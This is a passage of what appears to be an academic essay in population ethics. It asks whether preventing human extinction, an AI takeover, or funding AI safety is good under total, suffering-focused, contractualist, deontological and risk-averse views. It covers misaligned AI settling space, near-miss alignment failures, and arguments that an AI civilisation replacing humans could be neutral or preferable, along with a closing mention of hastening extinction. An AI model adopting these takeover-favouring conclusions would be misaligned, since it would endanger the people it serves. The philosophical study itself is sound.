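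On the same figures, Barnett's neutral result requires the AI and human civilisations to be almost exactly equal in value. The human future is worth 20,500 billion units on the total view. If an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much, preventing a takeover that kills everyone still saves 2,050 billion units, plus the 82 billion that the living would lose. If the AI civilisation would be more than 0.4% better than the human one, the total view favours the takeover. The deaths of the living decide the matter only if the two are almost exactly equal, and then no more is at stake on the total view than on the narrow person-affecting view. Barnett gives good reasons to doubt which civilisation would be better, but not to think that the difference is small.

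### Comparing the verdicts on takeover

Suppose AIs kill everyone and create 8.2 trillion AIs with an average well-being of 20, replacing a future of 820 billion humans with an average of 25. The total view favours the AIs by a wide margin because there are ten times as many of them, and so does a critical-level view with a level of 10. If the critical level is 20, the AIs add no value and the human future is better. The average view also favours the humans. So does one of Thomas's wide theories, if we extend it to AIs, because it compares the two groups' averages and doesn't count extra happy lives as a benefit. On his other wide theory, the extra AIs cancel the reasons against the takeover without creating a reason for it, so either choice is permissible.

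AI lives might also be very short. Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy run by digital copies of human minds, many of which would exist for only minutes or hours to finish a single task. Each copy's lifetime welfare would probably fall below a positive critical level, so trillions of them would be a catastrophe on a critical-level view. But a human-controlled economy could use such copies too, so this isn't a reason to prevent AI takeover unless AIs would create more of them.

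Some people care about humanity itself, apart from the well-being of its members. Mogensen discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's argument that humanity's unique capacities make it worth preserving for its own sake. On this view, AI successors could not make up for the loss of humanity, however happy they were. Barnett calls the position human species preservationism and rejects it as speciesist. He notes that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by a century to lower extinction risk by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result. Mogensen doubts that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, because it is capable of such great evil.

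The narrow person-affecting view is therefore the only main axiology that clearly favours preventing both extinction and a deadly takeover. It clearly favours the safety programme, but not the one-year delay. Barnett thinks a substantial delay would probably harm people alive today unless AI has at least a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. He thinks that on the total view, delaying AI for the sake of alignment is as close to neutral as alignment itself. The total view usually puts the most at stake, but whether it favours preventing takeover depends on what the AIs would be like.

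The table sets aside financial costs and assumes that a takeover would kill everyone alive.

| View | Prevent extinction? | What the verdict depends on | Prevent takeover? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes, if the future is good overall | Well-being of future people and animals | Could go either way | Which civilisation has more total well-being |
| Critical-level | Could go either way | Whether future lives average above the level | Could go either way | Which civilisation has more well-being above the level |
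| Average | Could go either way | Whether future lives beat the average so far | Could go either way | Which civilisation leaves the higher average |
| Variable-value | Could go either way | The average so far, and how many have already lived | Could go either way | Mostly the average, once populations are large |
| Wide person-affecting | Yes, if future lives are good on average | Gains to the living | Could go either way | Whether AIs would be better off than future humans, and whether extra happy lives can cancel harms |
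| Narrow person-affecting | Yes | Gains to the living | Yes | Gains to the living |

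## How much credence in suffering-focused views reverses the verdict

A future in which average well-being is 25 could still contain billions of miserable lives. On the total view, enough happy lives outweigh them. Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, so on these views the same future can be worse than extinction. Someone who finds both kinds of view plausible needs to know how much credence in a suffering-focused view would make survival bad in expectation.

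Suppose survival is worth +V on an optimistic view, such as the total view with a happy future, and −kV on a suffering-focused view. With credence q in the suffering-focused view and the rest in the optimistic one, the expected value of survival is

(1 − q)V − qkV = V[1 − q(1 + k)]

The expected value of survival is negative if q is above 1/(1 + k). If the stakes are equal on both views, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to about 9% if k is 10, and to about 1% if k is 100. Credence below the threshold still lowers the expected value of survival, to 45% of V if k is 10 and q is 5%.

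These thresholds assume that the decision-maker splits all their credence between two views. Someone might instead have 30% in the optimistic view, 5% in the suffering-focused one and 65% in the narrow person-affecting view. If future people average 25, only 0.4% as much is at stake on the narrow view as on the total view, so the 65% has almost no effect on the sum. With k at 10, survival comes out bad even though 5% is below the 9% threshold. The threshold applies to the suffering-focused view's share of the combined credence in the two high-stakes views, which here is 5 out of 35, or 14%.

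### Why estimates of k differ

People disagree about how much suffering a spacefaring civilisation would contain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, built a model in which humans settle other planets and take animals with them. The future was good when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominated, but bad when they used the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals dominated. The square root gives small animals more weight, since a creature with a millionth of our neurons then counts for a thousandth as much as we do. Digital minds add to the uncertainty, because future people might create them in vast numbers as tools, and nobody knows whether such minds would be happy by default.

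Lukas Gloor, who has set out priorities for people who mainly want to prevent bad outcomes, is fairly pessimistic. He guesses that a near-perfect future is about 40 times less likely than the many futures in which humanity settles space with much less happiness. But he also thinks that most futures with a lot of suffering would contain some happiness, and that many of them would contain more happiness than suffering.

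People also disagree about how much weight to give suffering. One argument for giving it extra weight starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, an implication of the total view. On that view, a world of a million people at well-being 100 (a total of 100 million) is worse than a world with a billion people in torment at −100 and another 100.2 billion at 1 (a total of 200 million). Counting suffering ten times as heavily doesn't avoid the problem, since slightly more than a trillion people at 1 would then be enough to make the second world better.

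In a detailed critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article, Anthony DiGiovanni takes this as a reason to consider views on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. On such a view k has no upper limit, so even the tiniest credence could reverse the verdict. DiGiovanni does not think a tiny credence should settle the matter, any more than a tiny credence in absolute moral prohibitions should. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues recommend his critique in their own reply to the article.

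Suppose the future contains r units of suffering for each unit of happiness, and the suffering-focused view counts suffering w times as heavily as the optimistic view does. Survival is then worth 1 − r on the optimistic view and 1 − wr on the suffering-focused one, so it is bad in expectation when credence in the suffering-focused view exceeds (1 − r) / ((w − 1)r). The table gives this threshold.

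| Suffering as a share of happiness | Weight of 10 | Weight of 100 | Weight of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | Never | 10% |
| 5% | Never | 19% | 2% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% | 0.4% |

Gloor thinks a view has to give extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times the weight of extreme happiness before preventing bad futures clearly takes priority. Mild suffering-focused views may therefore favour survival, so credence in them shouldn't count towards q.

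The table also assumes that a unit of happiness has the same weight on both views. If a unit of suffering has the same weight on both instead, and the suffering-focused view discounts happiness a hundredfold, the 19% in the table becomes 96%.

### Whether survival could reduce suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settling space looks bad on strongly suffering-focused views if the universe would otherwise stay empty. But if humanity died out, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, or aliens could settle the region of space that we would have settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect us to prefer what human descendants would do, because our values probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain.

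Suppose there is a 50% chance that another civilisation would replace ours if humans went extinct. It would cause as much suffering as ours but be worth half as much on the optimistic view. Preventing human extinction is then worth 0.75V on the optimistic view and −0.5kV on the suffering-focused one. With k at 10, the credence in the suffering-focused view needed to reverse the verdict rises from 9% to 13%.

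For someone who already thinks human expansion is bad, this argument makes survival good only if the others would be much worse than us. According to DiGiovanni, they would have to be more than 1/p times as bad, where p is the chance that they would replace us. At 50%, that means more than twice as bad. They would also start later and so reach less of space, since a new species on Earth would need millions of years to reach our level of technology and aliens might need billions. Humans are our only example of a species that might settle space, which is far too little evidence to say that others would be twice as bad.

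Our descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that people may discover that the universe is full of beings they care about, and find ways to help them. Their estimate of this benefit assumes that future people will spend 40 times as much on aims we would share after reflection as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni accepts the rest of the estimate but thinks the ratio is at most 10, which is low enough to reverse the result. Nobody can measure this ratio, so the estimate gives little support to either side.

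Wild animals on Earth are a less speculative case, because humans might one day learn to improve their lives. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest arguments for human survival on a suffering-focused view, but he points out that people could also spread wildlife to other planets or simulate it. Even a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on the scale of a million Earths adds one Earth's worth of expected suffering, enough to cancel the benefit of ending all wild-animal suffering here.

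Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a stronger argument about catastrophes that humanity would survive. Work against pandemics and nuclear war prevents many more such catastrophes than extinctions. The survivors might have crueller values, cooperate less and develop AI in an arms race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing these catastrophes does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinctions. DiGiovanni agrees that the danger is real but thinks people who worry about it should work on it directly, because the cheapest ways to prevent extinction are probably not the cheapest ways to prevent lesser catastrophes. The argument also gives little support to the safety programme because, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz note, misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a catastrophe from which humanity recovers.

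Another possible benefit of survival is that wiser descendants could decide whether to settle space at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth fairly little, because people wise and selfless enough to hold back would probably have settled space humanely anyway, while the indifferent or malicious rulers who would cause most of the suffering would not hold back. In their model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option adds only 0.07.

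They conclude that reducing extinction risk from causes other than AI is extremely good on some views and about neutral on the most sceptical view they can construct. They call this robustly positive, but an option that is neutral on one view fails the test of agreement on direction. DiGiovanni argues that even this conclusion is too optimistic, and that work with a positive expected value may still not be the best use of resources. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) supports the second point, arguing that many interventions can shape the long-term future without reducing existential risk.

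Neither DiGiovanni nor Gloor wants anyone to try to increase the risk of extinction. Both think people who want to reduce suffering should cooperate with those who hold other values. DiGiovanni also warns that trying to increase extinction risk could cause other catastrophes and would discredit the cause of reducing suffering.

### Ignorance about the future's net value

Some people may feel unable to say whether the long-term future would be good or bad. Kruus's *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, argues it is plausible that we know nothing about this. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. Common estimates of the future's value, however, assume that people will have good lives for at least 100 million years. Kruus reasons that if we know nothing, every good future has an equally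 likely bad counterpart, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. We would then be exactly at the threshold, as if k were 1 and q were 50%.

Only the benefits to people alive today would then remain. Kruus tests how this changes an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion on health systems to cut biological extinction risk by 1% of its current level. They used three models of the risk, each with a high and a low figure, and assumed that extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion years of life, all of them good. On five of the six figures, the spending costs less than $100 per year of life, which Kruus takes as the price at GiveWell's recommended charities. Counting only 8 billion living people with 50 years each, he finds that the spending is still cheaper than the charities on just one of the six figures, but that a 50.1% chance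 of a good future is enough to make it cheaper on four.

Both results seem to omit the 1% factor from the size of the risk reduction. Counting 400 billion years of life instead of 10 quadrillion makes the benefit 25,000 times smaller, so the cheapest figure should rise from $0.125 to about $3,100, but Kruus gives $32. With the 1% included, none of the six is cheaper than the charities when we count only the living. If the future is either entirely good or entirely bad, the chance that it is good has to be about 66%, not 50.1%, for four of them to be cheaper. Complete ignorance therefore weakens the case more than Kruus reports, and slight optimism does less to restore it.

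The result also depends on how much safety the money buys and how many people could live in the future. The safety programme is an optimistic example. Suppose 820 billion future people would all have either good lives, each counting as a life saved, or bad lives, each counting as a life lost. At a 50% chance of a good future, only the benefits to people alive today matter, so GiveWell's charities are better. At about 51.2%, the programme matches even the cheapest of them. Below 49.5%, it does more harm than good. Few people could say where in that range their own estimate lies.

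Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason to think the chance is above 50%, and it doesn't require a detailed forecast. Future people will try to bring about what they value. We would probably share some of their values on reflection, and they are unlikely to value exactly what we find terrible. A good future would then be more likely than its opposite. The argument's weakness is that people can cause great suffering without wanting it, as they do in factory farming. The argument supports optimism if happiness and suffering count equally, but supports it much less on a strongly suffering-focused view.

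### Why misaligned AI is different

Preventing extinction makes a future civilisation more likely, whereas preventing an AI takeover may only change who runs it. Kruus cites Greaves and MacAskill's point that reducing the risk from AI could therefore be valuable even if the future would be bad overall. If a long-lasting civilisation will exist either way, we have reason to make it less bad.

Gloor calls views "downside-focused" if in practice they give priority to preventing bad outcomes. He thinks preventing extinction by pandemics or nuclear war is unpromising on these views and may be harmful. Civilisation would probably recover from most such catastrophes, but he estimates preventing them all would make settling space 10% to 20% more likely. He tentatively thinks the added risk of vast suffering outweighs the benefits of a more stable world.

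A misaligned AI, by contrast, would probably settle space itself, because almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more resources. It might create minds that suffer, either as parts of its software or in detailed simulations of evolution, and have no reason to stop. AIs with different goals might also fight or threaten one another. An aligned AI that cared about suffering would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid it. For example, it might run fewer simulations or design its digital workers to be happy. Gloor concludes that alignment work is probably good on downside-focused views.

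Alignment work could still make things worse if it produces AIs that are almost aligned. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible might misunderstand happiness and create minds that suffer. Developers might permanently give an AI a definition of suffering that leaves out simple digital minds, and human values might lead that AI to create more minds than a misaligned AI would. An AI might also faithfully serve cruel people. Even a well-aligned AI could provoke harm, because a rival AI could threaten to cause suffering to make it give up resources, a threat that would be useless against an AI that didn't care about suffering.

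How much these failures matter depends on how often they happen and how bad they are. Suppose a misaligned future contains 100 units of suffering and an aligned one contains 20. Suppose also that alignment work lowers the chance of misalignment by ten percentage points, raising the chance of an aligned future by nine points and the chance of a near miss by one. The work then increases expected suffering only if the near miss contains more than 820 units, over eight times as much as ordinary misalignment. If the chances of an aligned future and a near miss each rise by five points instead, the threshold falls to 180 units.

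Gloor expects most near misses to be about as bad as ordinary misalignment, with a few much worse. He judges alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers give little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. He is more confident about AI policy that prevents arms races.

DiGiovanni thinks, very tentatively, that misaligned AIs might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Human values could lead people to spread life, including life that suffers, while a misaligned AI might create minds only when they were useful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz disagree, and think nearly all moral views would favour a future shaped by human values over one shaped by an AI with arbitrary goals. Gloor gives a clear reason why indifferent AIs would be dangerous, but such AIs might create fewer minds as well as care less about them.

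### Which direction survives

The table shows how low credence in a suffering-focused view must be for prevention to be good in expectation. For takeover, it assumes that an AI civilisation would be worth nothing on the optimistic view. The last column assumes that humans would cause more suffering than the AIs, by a tenth of the harm the suffering-focused view attributes to human survival.

| k | Extinction with no successors | Takeover, if AIs would cause more suffering | Takeover, if humans would cause slightly more |
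|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Good at any credence | 91% |
| 10 | 9% | Good at any credence | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | Good at any credence | 9% |

If Barnett is right that an AI civilisation could be worth as much as a human one on the total view, the optimistic view is neutral about AI takeover. Any credence above zero in the suffering-focused view then determines whether preventing takeover is better, and it favours prevention if the AIs would cause more suffering than humans would.

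The extinction thresholds apply to the safety programme, because it prevents an extinction with no machine civilisation afterwards. With k at 10 and a 20% credence in suffering-focused views, the programme does harm in expectation. A programme that prevented AI takeovers instead would do good, even if humans would cause slightly more suffering than the AIs would. The same thresholds apply to the half-point cut in extinction risk from the one-year delay. But if the delay also gave developers time to avoid an arms race and the worst alignment failures, it could be good on a suffering-focused view too.

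## What contractualist, deontological and virtue ethics say

An axiology ranks outcomes, but many people think that what someone ought to do also depends on whose rights an act would violate, who could fairly object to it and what sort of character it shows. Contractualists, deontologists and virtue ethicists can all agree that a world with 820 billion more happy people would be far better, and still deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about.

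### Who can complain about extinction

Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, think an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People can object only on their own behalf, so the decision-maker compares complaints one at a time instead of adding them up.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. People who never exist have no lives that could go worse, so they seem to have no complaint. On this view, extinction would wrong no one if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody was distressed about it, but an AI that killed everyone would wrong all 8.2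 billion people alive.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, uses the term "equivalence views" for positions like this, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On "further-loss views", such as the total view if the future would be happy, the absence of later generations makes extinction worse.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism itself prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. But accepting such claims would change little here, because a baby alive today has a whole life to lose. The 820 billion possible people would add many complaints, but none stronger than the baby's.

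### Why a small cut in risk creates a weak claim

In *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, Curran (2022) imagines a philanthropist who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI safety research that protects a country of 100 million people. The research would cut the risk that they all die in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. That saves fifty lives in expectation, but Curran argues that anyone sceptical about adding up different people's complaints should treat the patients, because the research reduces each person's risk by so little.

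Her case for that scepticism starts with a runaway train that a bystander can stop before it kills an unconscious man, though stopping it will make every passenger very late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. Strict contractualists therefore never add complaints together. Others add them only when each is strong enough compared with the complaint on the other side, so saving ten people from paralysis could outweigh saving one from death.

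Contractualists can measure a complaint about risk in two ways. The strength of an ex ante complaint is the change in a particular person's prospects. An ex post complaint belongs to whoever would end up dying, and is discounted by how unlikely the policy is to make the difference. Suppose five doses of a drug could either cure Bernard, who is dying, or vaccinate five people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease and die. Bernard's complaint is five times as strong as anyone else's ex ante, but the complaints are equal ex post because someone dies either way.

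Arthur's research loses on both measures. Ex ante, it cuts each person's risk of death by five in ten million, while each patient gains almost certain survival. Curran thinks the smaller complaints should not count towards a total at all. To decide whether a complaint is too weak to count, she asks whether someone may refuse to save a life to avoid the same harm. For example, a passer-by should cross a road to help a choking child despite a tiny risk of being hit by a car.

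Judging the research ex post doesn't help, because everyone's risk is linked. Either all 100 million people die or none do, and the research has a 99.99995% chance of making no difference. Arthur therefore can't tell the ten patients that he expects to save fifty people by letting them die. He could if each of the 100 million faced a separate risk.

The safety programme cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, which is 2,000 times as much protection as Arthur's research gives. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, that reduction is roughly equal to an American's risk of dying in a car accident over a decade. It is less obvious that someone must accept a risk that large to save a stranger, so contractualists who allow some adding might count these complaints. But a strict contractualist can't, and if treating a dying patient costs $1 million, they would spend $100 billion on saving 100,000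 patients rather than on preventing 8.2 million expected deaths.

Bed nets also work by reducing many small risks. MacAskill and colleagues cite £20 for protecting eight children, or a little over $3 per child. At GiveWell's $5,500 per life saved, a net cuts each child's risk of death by around 1 in 1,700. Unlike the risk of extinction, these risks are largely independent of one another, so someone who buys thousands of nets can be almost sure of saving a child.

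The table shows the strength of the strongest complaint against not funding each option, as a share of a complaint about certain death.

| Use of the money | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Safety programme | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Bed nets | About 1 in 1,700 | Nearly full strength |
| Treating patients who will otherwise die | Nearly full strength | Nearly full strength |

A strict contractualist who judges complaints ex ante would rank the programme slightly above nets, while one who judges them ex post would rank nets far above the programme. Both would rank treating the patients above the programme. But if the money would otherwise stay with American taxpayers, the programme is clearly worth its cost, because losing $294 gives someone a much weaker complaint than facing an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of dying.

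In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen thinks nobody should take seriously the view that saving one person for certain always comes before giving each member of a larger group a tiny chance of an equal benefit. That view would require us to save one known patient instead of vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. This is a powerful objection to judging complaints ex ante, but not to judging them ex post, since the vaccine would almost certainly save people.

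Ex post judgements face a different problem. Suppose a society faces a thousand separate dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and turns down every precaution because some patient always has a stronger claim. The chance that at least one of the dangers kills everyone is 63%. The precautions would have had strong claims behind them only if considered together, and it is hard to believe that the right answer depends on how officials divide up their decisions. Curran doesn't insist that scepticism about adding is correct. She thinks a plausible theory should support saving the man from the train and also permit work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no consistent theory does both.

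The one-year delay fares worse than the programme. It lowers everyone's risk of extinction by 1 in 200, but some people will die during the extra year. If AI medicine would have given one of them a 2% chance of survival, the delay leaves her worse off by 1.5 percentage points, three times what a healthy person gains. Her complaint is stronger than the healthy person's whenever that chance is above about 1%. Ex post, the complaints against the delay are also stronger unless AI medicine is very unlikely to save anyone in time. A contractualist who judges complaints only by effects on well-being would therefore probably reject the delay.

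### Imposing a risk and withholding a cure

That result treats failing to cure someone as equivalent to killing them. Deontologists usually disagree. They accept constraints, which are limits on what we may do to people even for a good outcome, and many also hold that exposing people to a new danger without their consent is worse than leaving them in a danger they already face. A company that launches a dangerous AI puts 8.2 billion people at risk without their consent, whereas if it waits, people die of diseases it did not cause.

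The distinction between imposing a risk and failing to prevent a death can favour caution where a simple count of deaths doesn't. If a one-year delay prevents 41 million deaths from the imposed risk, but AI medicine would have prevented all 62 million deaths during that year, more people die with the delay than without it. Delaying is still better if a death from an imposed risk counts more than about 1.5 times as much as a death that someone failed to prevent.

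A patient could reply that delaying AI medicine also does harm. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns harms the swimmer. By the same reasoning, a government that bans willing developers from working obstructs a benefit, while a company that pauses its own work only withholds one. The distinction between harming and failing to help therefore more clearly supports a voluntary pause than one imposed by law.

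But obstruction can be justified. The police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, even if the patient inside dies as a result. If developers have no right to endanger everyone, patients have no right to a cure that requires doing so. Whether obstruction is justified then depends on how much risk people may impose on one another.

A workable rule has to permit some risk of killing someone, perhaps when the risk is small or when people impose it on each other for mutual benefit. Curran mentions a flight path over a small island, where a plane might crash and kill an inhabitant. If that person's complaint counted in full however unlikely the crash was, flying would be wrong, and so would driving. Giving up the absolute ban also makes the theory easier to compare with others, because absolute duties are hard to score on a common scale.

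An early launch does badly even under this more permissive rule. The extra 0.5 percentage points of risk is about five times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over a decade. For someone with less than a 0.5% chance of dying in the coming year, which includes most young adults, launching a year earlier raises their overall risk of dying even if AI medicine would prevent every death. They would bear that risk mainly for the benefit of people who are old or ill. A vote might count as consent within one country, but not for everyone else in the world.

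Deontologists' view of the safety programme depends on who funds it. Developers who create a danger have a duty to reduce it, and they can't discharge that duty by buying bed nets, just as a drunk driver can't make up for endangering people by donating to a hospital. For these developers, the programme could be worth its cost and come first, unless there is a cheaper way to remove the danger or they should stop building. For a donor who played no part in creating the risk, the programme is aid. Deontologists generally leave people some freedom over whom to help, so the donor may support the programme but need not rank it above nets.

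### Whether a vast future creates a duty

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the best option is usually the one with the best prospects for the far future. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that we ought to choose that option. They try to show that we ought to by appealing to what Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle, the view that constraints and personal freedoms matter little once enough value is at stake.

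Mogensen rejects the principle that a large enough amount of value always creates a duty. He borrows Scanlon's case of Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast. Mogensen thinks that with enough viewers, the outcome would be better if the match continued, because we could replace Jones's pain with slightly milder pain for many more people, making the outcome worse, and repeat this step until there are only annoyed viewers. Yet many people believe we should rescue Jones however many are watching.

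Mogensen puts more weight on a version of Clare's choice. Hiroko can conceive now and have a child who will be blind, or wait a year and have a different child who will be sighted. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers well-being, so waiting would be better, but he doubts that she has to wait. It would be permissible for her to have the blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than the sighted child. This doesn't prove that she may have the blind child rather than the sighted one, but he thinks anyone who denies it owes an explanation. Even if she faced the same choice a million times, making the total difference in value enormous, she would presumably still be free to choose either way.

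Mogensen distinguishes a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one. The chance to save a life at great personal risk justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. But it doesn't require anyone to give up an afternoon of video games, even though the lunch promise would. He suggests that a happy new life can justify an act but never require it, while a miserable one can require us to prevent it. On this view, happy lives can justify letting humanity continue despite the miserable lives that will come with it, so we don't have to end the human race to spare those who would suffer.

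On this view, the benefits to people alive today might require a government to fund the safety programme, while the benefits to future people could justify spending more but not require it. If AI medicine would prevent every death, the delay would cause a net loss of 21 million lives among people alive today. The 4.1 billion expected future lives could justify a government in accepting that loss, but could not require it to.

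However, if the power to justify sacrifices keeps growing with the number of future people, a government could be allowed, though not required, to impose almost any sacrifice on the living, including the extreme ones that worried Shulman and Thornley. Mogensen's view therefore needs firm constraints on what a government may do to people for the sake of the future.

### Virtue and what we owe the past

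Ord asks what a virtuous civilisation would do. As Mogensen describes his position, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom and institutions to live with that power. Ord treats this partly as a failure of humanity's collective prudence and patience. If humanity could last another million years, waiting one year for AI is like waiting 42 minutes in an eighty-year life, and a person who took an extra 1-in-200 chance of death to save 42 minutes would be reckless. But no individual lives the whole of humanity's life. The people who would die during the delay lose far more than 42 minutes, and compassion for them is also a virtue.

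Kaczmarek and Beard argue in a later paper that causing extinction would wrong past generations by making their sacrifices for posterity less worthwhile. This gives us a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't rely on the claims of possible people. The argument is less helpful on the delay, because past generations also made sacrifices for medicine, and it doesn't tell us how much the living should give up for the sake of those past efforts.

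Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts his case for preserving humanity for its own sake with the case for maximising the number of happy lives. If humanity's value doesn't depend much on how many people there are, a catastrophe that spares a few thousand people able to rebuild is very different from one that kills everyone. *‘Humanity’*, a later paper, notes that Frick leaves open what it means for humanity to survive. His argument therefore doesn't settle whether an AI civilisation that learned from human culture could count as humanity's continuation.

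In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler argues from what people already care about that, in one sense, the survival of the human race matters to us more than our own. He uses a doomsday scenario to show that if humanity were about to disappear, we would find it much harder to value other things and live worthwhile lives. So even someone who counts only the living should count their stake in having successors, which makes extinction worse for them than the loss of their remaining years. But the harm Scheffler describes comes from expecting extinction, and few people would feel any difference if the risk fell by 0.1 percentage point.

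The philosopher Toby Handfield expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the human species, and that the main reasons for prolonging it will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. If he is right, the case for survival will depend more and more on loyalty to humanity. People may reasonably act on that loyalty, but they can't expect someone who doesn't share it to agree.

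Virtue and tradition clearly favour work on safety. They don't establish that the programme is worth $100 billion or should come before bed nets, because generosity towards children at risk of malaria is as much a virtue as prudence. It is unclear whether they favour the delay at all, since prudence supports waiting, compassion for people who are ill supports going ahead, and virtue ethics has no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

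## Whether aversion to risk changes the verdict

The safety programme has a 99.9% chance of changing nothing. In most of the calculations so far, a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 8.2 billion people was worth exactly as much as saving 8.2 million for certain. Many people don't value gambles that way, but they can mean quite different things by "risk-averse".

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a study by the think tank Rethink Priorities on how to spend charitable money, starts with a choice between saving 10 people with 99% certainty and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The gamble saves 12 people in expectation and the safer option saves 9.9. Someone who hates the idea of achieving nothing will take the safer option. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcome might take the gamble even if it could save only 900, because losing those 900 people is the worst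 thing that can happen. A third person might avoid the gamble because they distrust the 1% figure.

### Aversion to bad outcomes for the world

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, uses a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome of a gamble, which we are certain to at least equal, and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. If the outcomes from worst to best are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the score is

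REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and r turns probabilities into weights between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%, so what happens when things go well counts for less. A higher exponent means more aversion to risk.

Suppose survival leads to a future worth +100 with a probability of 0.8 and a future worth −100 with a probability of 0.2, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of certain survival is 60. If a risk-averse rule weights the good future by p² instead of its probability p, survival scores −100 + 0.64 × 200, or 28. With p⁴ it scores about −18, so extinction ranks higher. The ranking changes at an exponent of about 3.1.

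p⁴ represents a lot of risk aversion, because it counts the worse half of outcomes 15 times as much as the better half. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that a person can reasonably care five times as much about the worse half as about the better half, but not much more. That ratio corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, at which certain survival still scores 12.

No government has to choose between certain survival and certain extinction. If the chance of survival is now 90%, the safety programme raises it to 90.1%, adding 0.08 percentage points to the chance of the good future and 0.02 to the chance of the bad one. With the p⁴ weighting, this raises the score by 0.075, from −27.91 to −27.84, compared with 0.06 without aversion to risk. So a person who ranks certain extinction above certain survival can still value the programme more than a risk-neutral person does.

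This happens because the score first falls and then rises as survival becomes more likely. With p⁴, it falls from 0 at certain extinction to about −35.5 at a 68% chance of survival, then rises to −18 at certain survival. When extinction is almost certain, a slightly higher chance of survival adds to the risk of a bad future that was barely possible before, while the good future is so unlikely that it gets almost no weight. At a 90% chance of survival, the bad future is already a real risk and the good one is likely enough to count. From that starting point, the programme lowers the score only if the exponent is above about 11.7, which means giving the worse half of outcomes more than 3,000 times as much weight as the better half.

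Buchak distinguishes "existential insurance", which makes a terrible outcome less likely, from an "existential lottery" ticket, which makes a wonderful outcome more likely. In her example, the terrible outcome is worth −100, the ordinary one 0 and the wonderful one +100. A donor can add about one unit to the ordinary outcome, cut the chance of the terrible outcome by one percentage point, or raise the chance of the wonderful outcome by one point. All three are equally good on average. A risk-averse donor prefers the insurance to the sure benefit and the sure benefit to the lottery ticket, and a risk-seeking donor ranks them in the opposite order. Neither ranks the sure benefit first, which is surprising because people often give caution as their reason for preferring a sure benefit, such as bed nets, to work on catastrophes.

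On the narrow person-affecting view, the safety programme is close to pure insurance, since few outcomes are worse for people alive today than everyone dying. If the risk of extinction starts at 10%, a person with the p² weighting treats the 8.2 million expected deaths the programme prevents like 14.8 million certain ones, which brings the cost to about $6,800 per death. With the strongest risk aversion Buchak considers reasonable, the cost falls to about $5,600, close to GiveWell's figure for bed nets but still above its figure for vitamin A.

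Risk aversion strengthens the case for the one-year delay even more. With p², cutting the risk from 10% to 9.5% counts as much as preventing 74 million certain deaths. That is more than the 62 million deaths in the extra year, even if AI medicine would have prevented all of them. A presentist whose exponent is above about 1.6 can therefore favour a delay that a risk-neutral presentist would reject.

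### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

On the total view, preventing extinction is partly a gamble, because a longer future might be wonderful or terrible. Pettigrew (2022) argues from this, in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, that risk-averse longtermists should favour hastening extinction.

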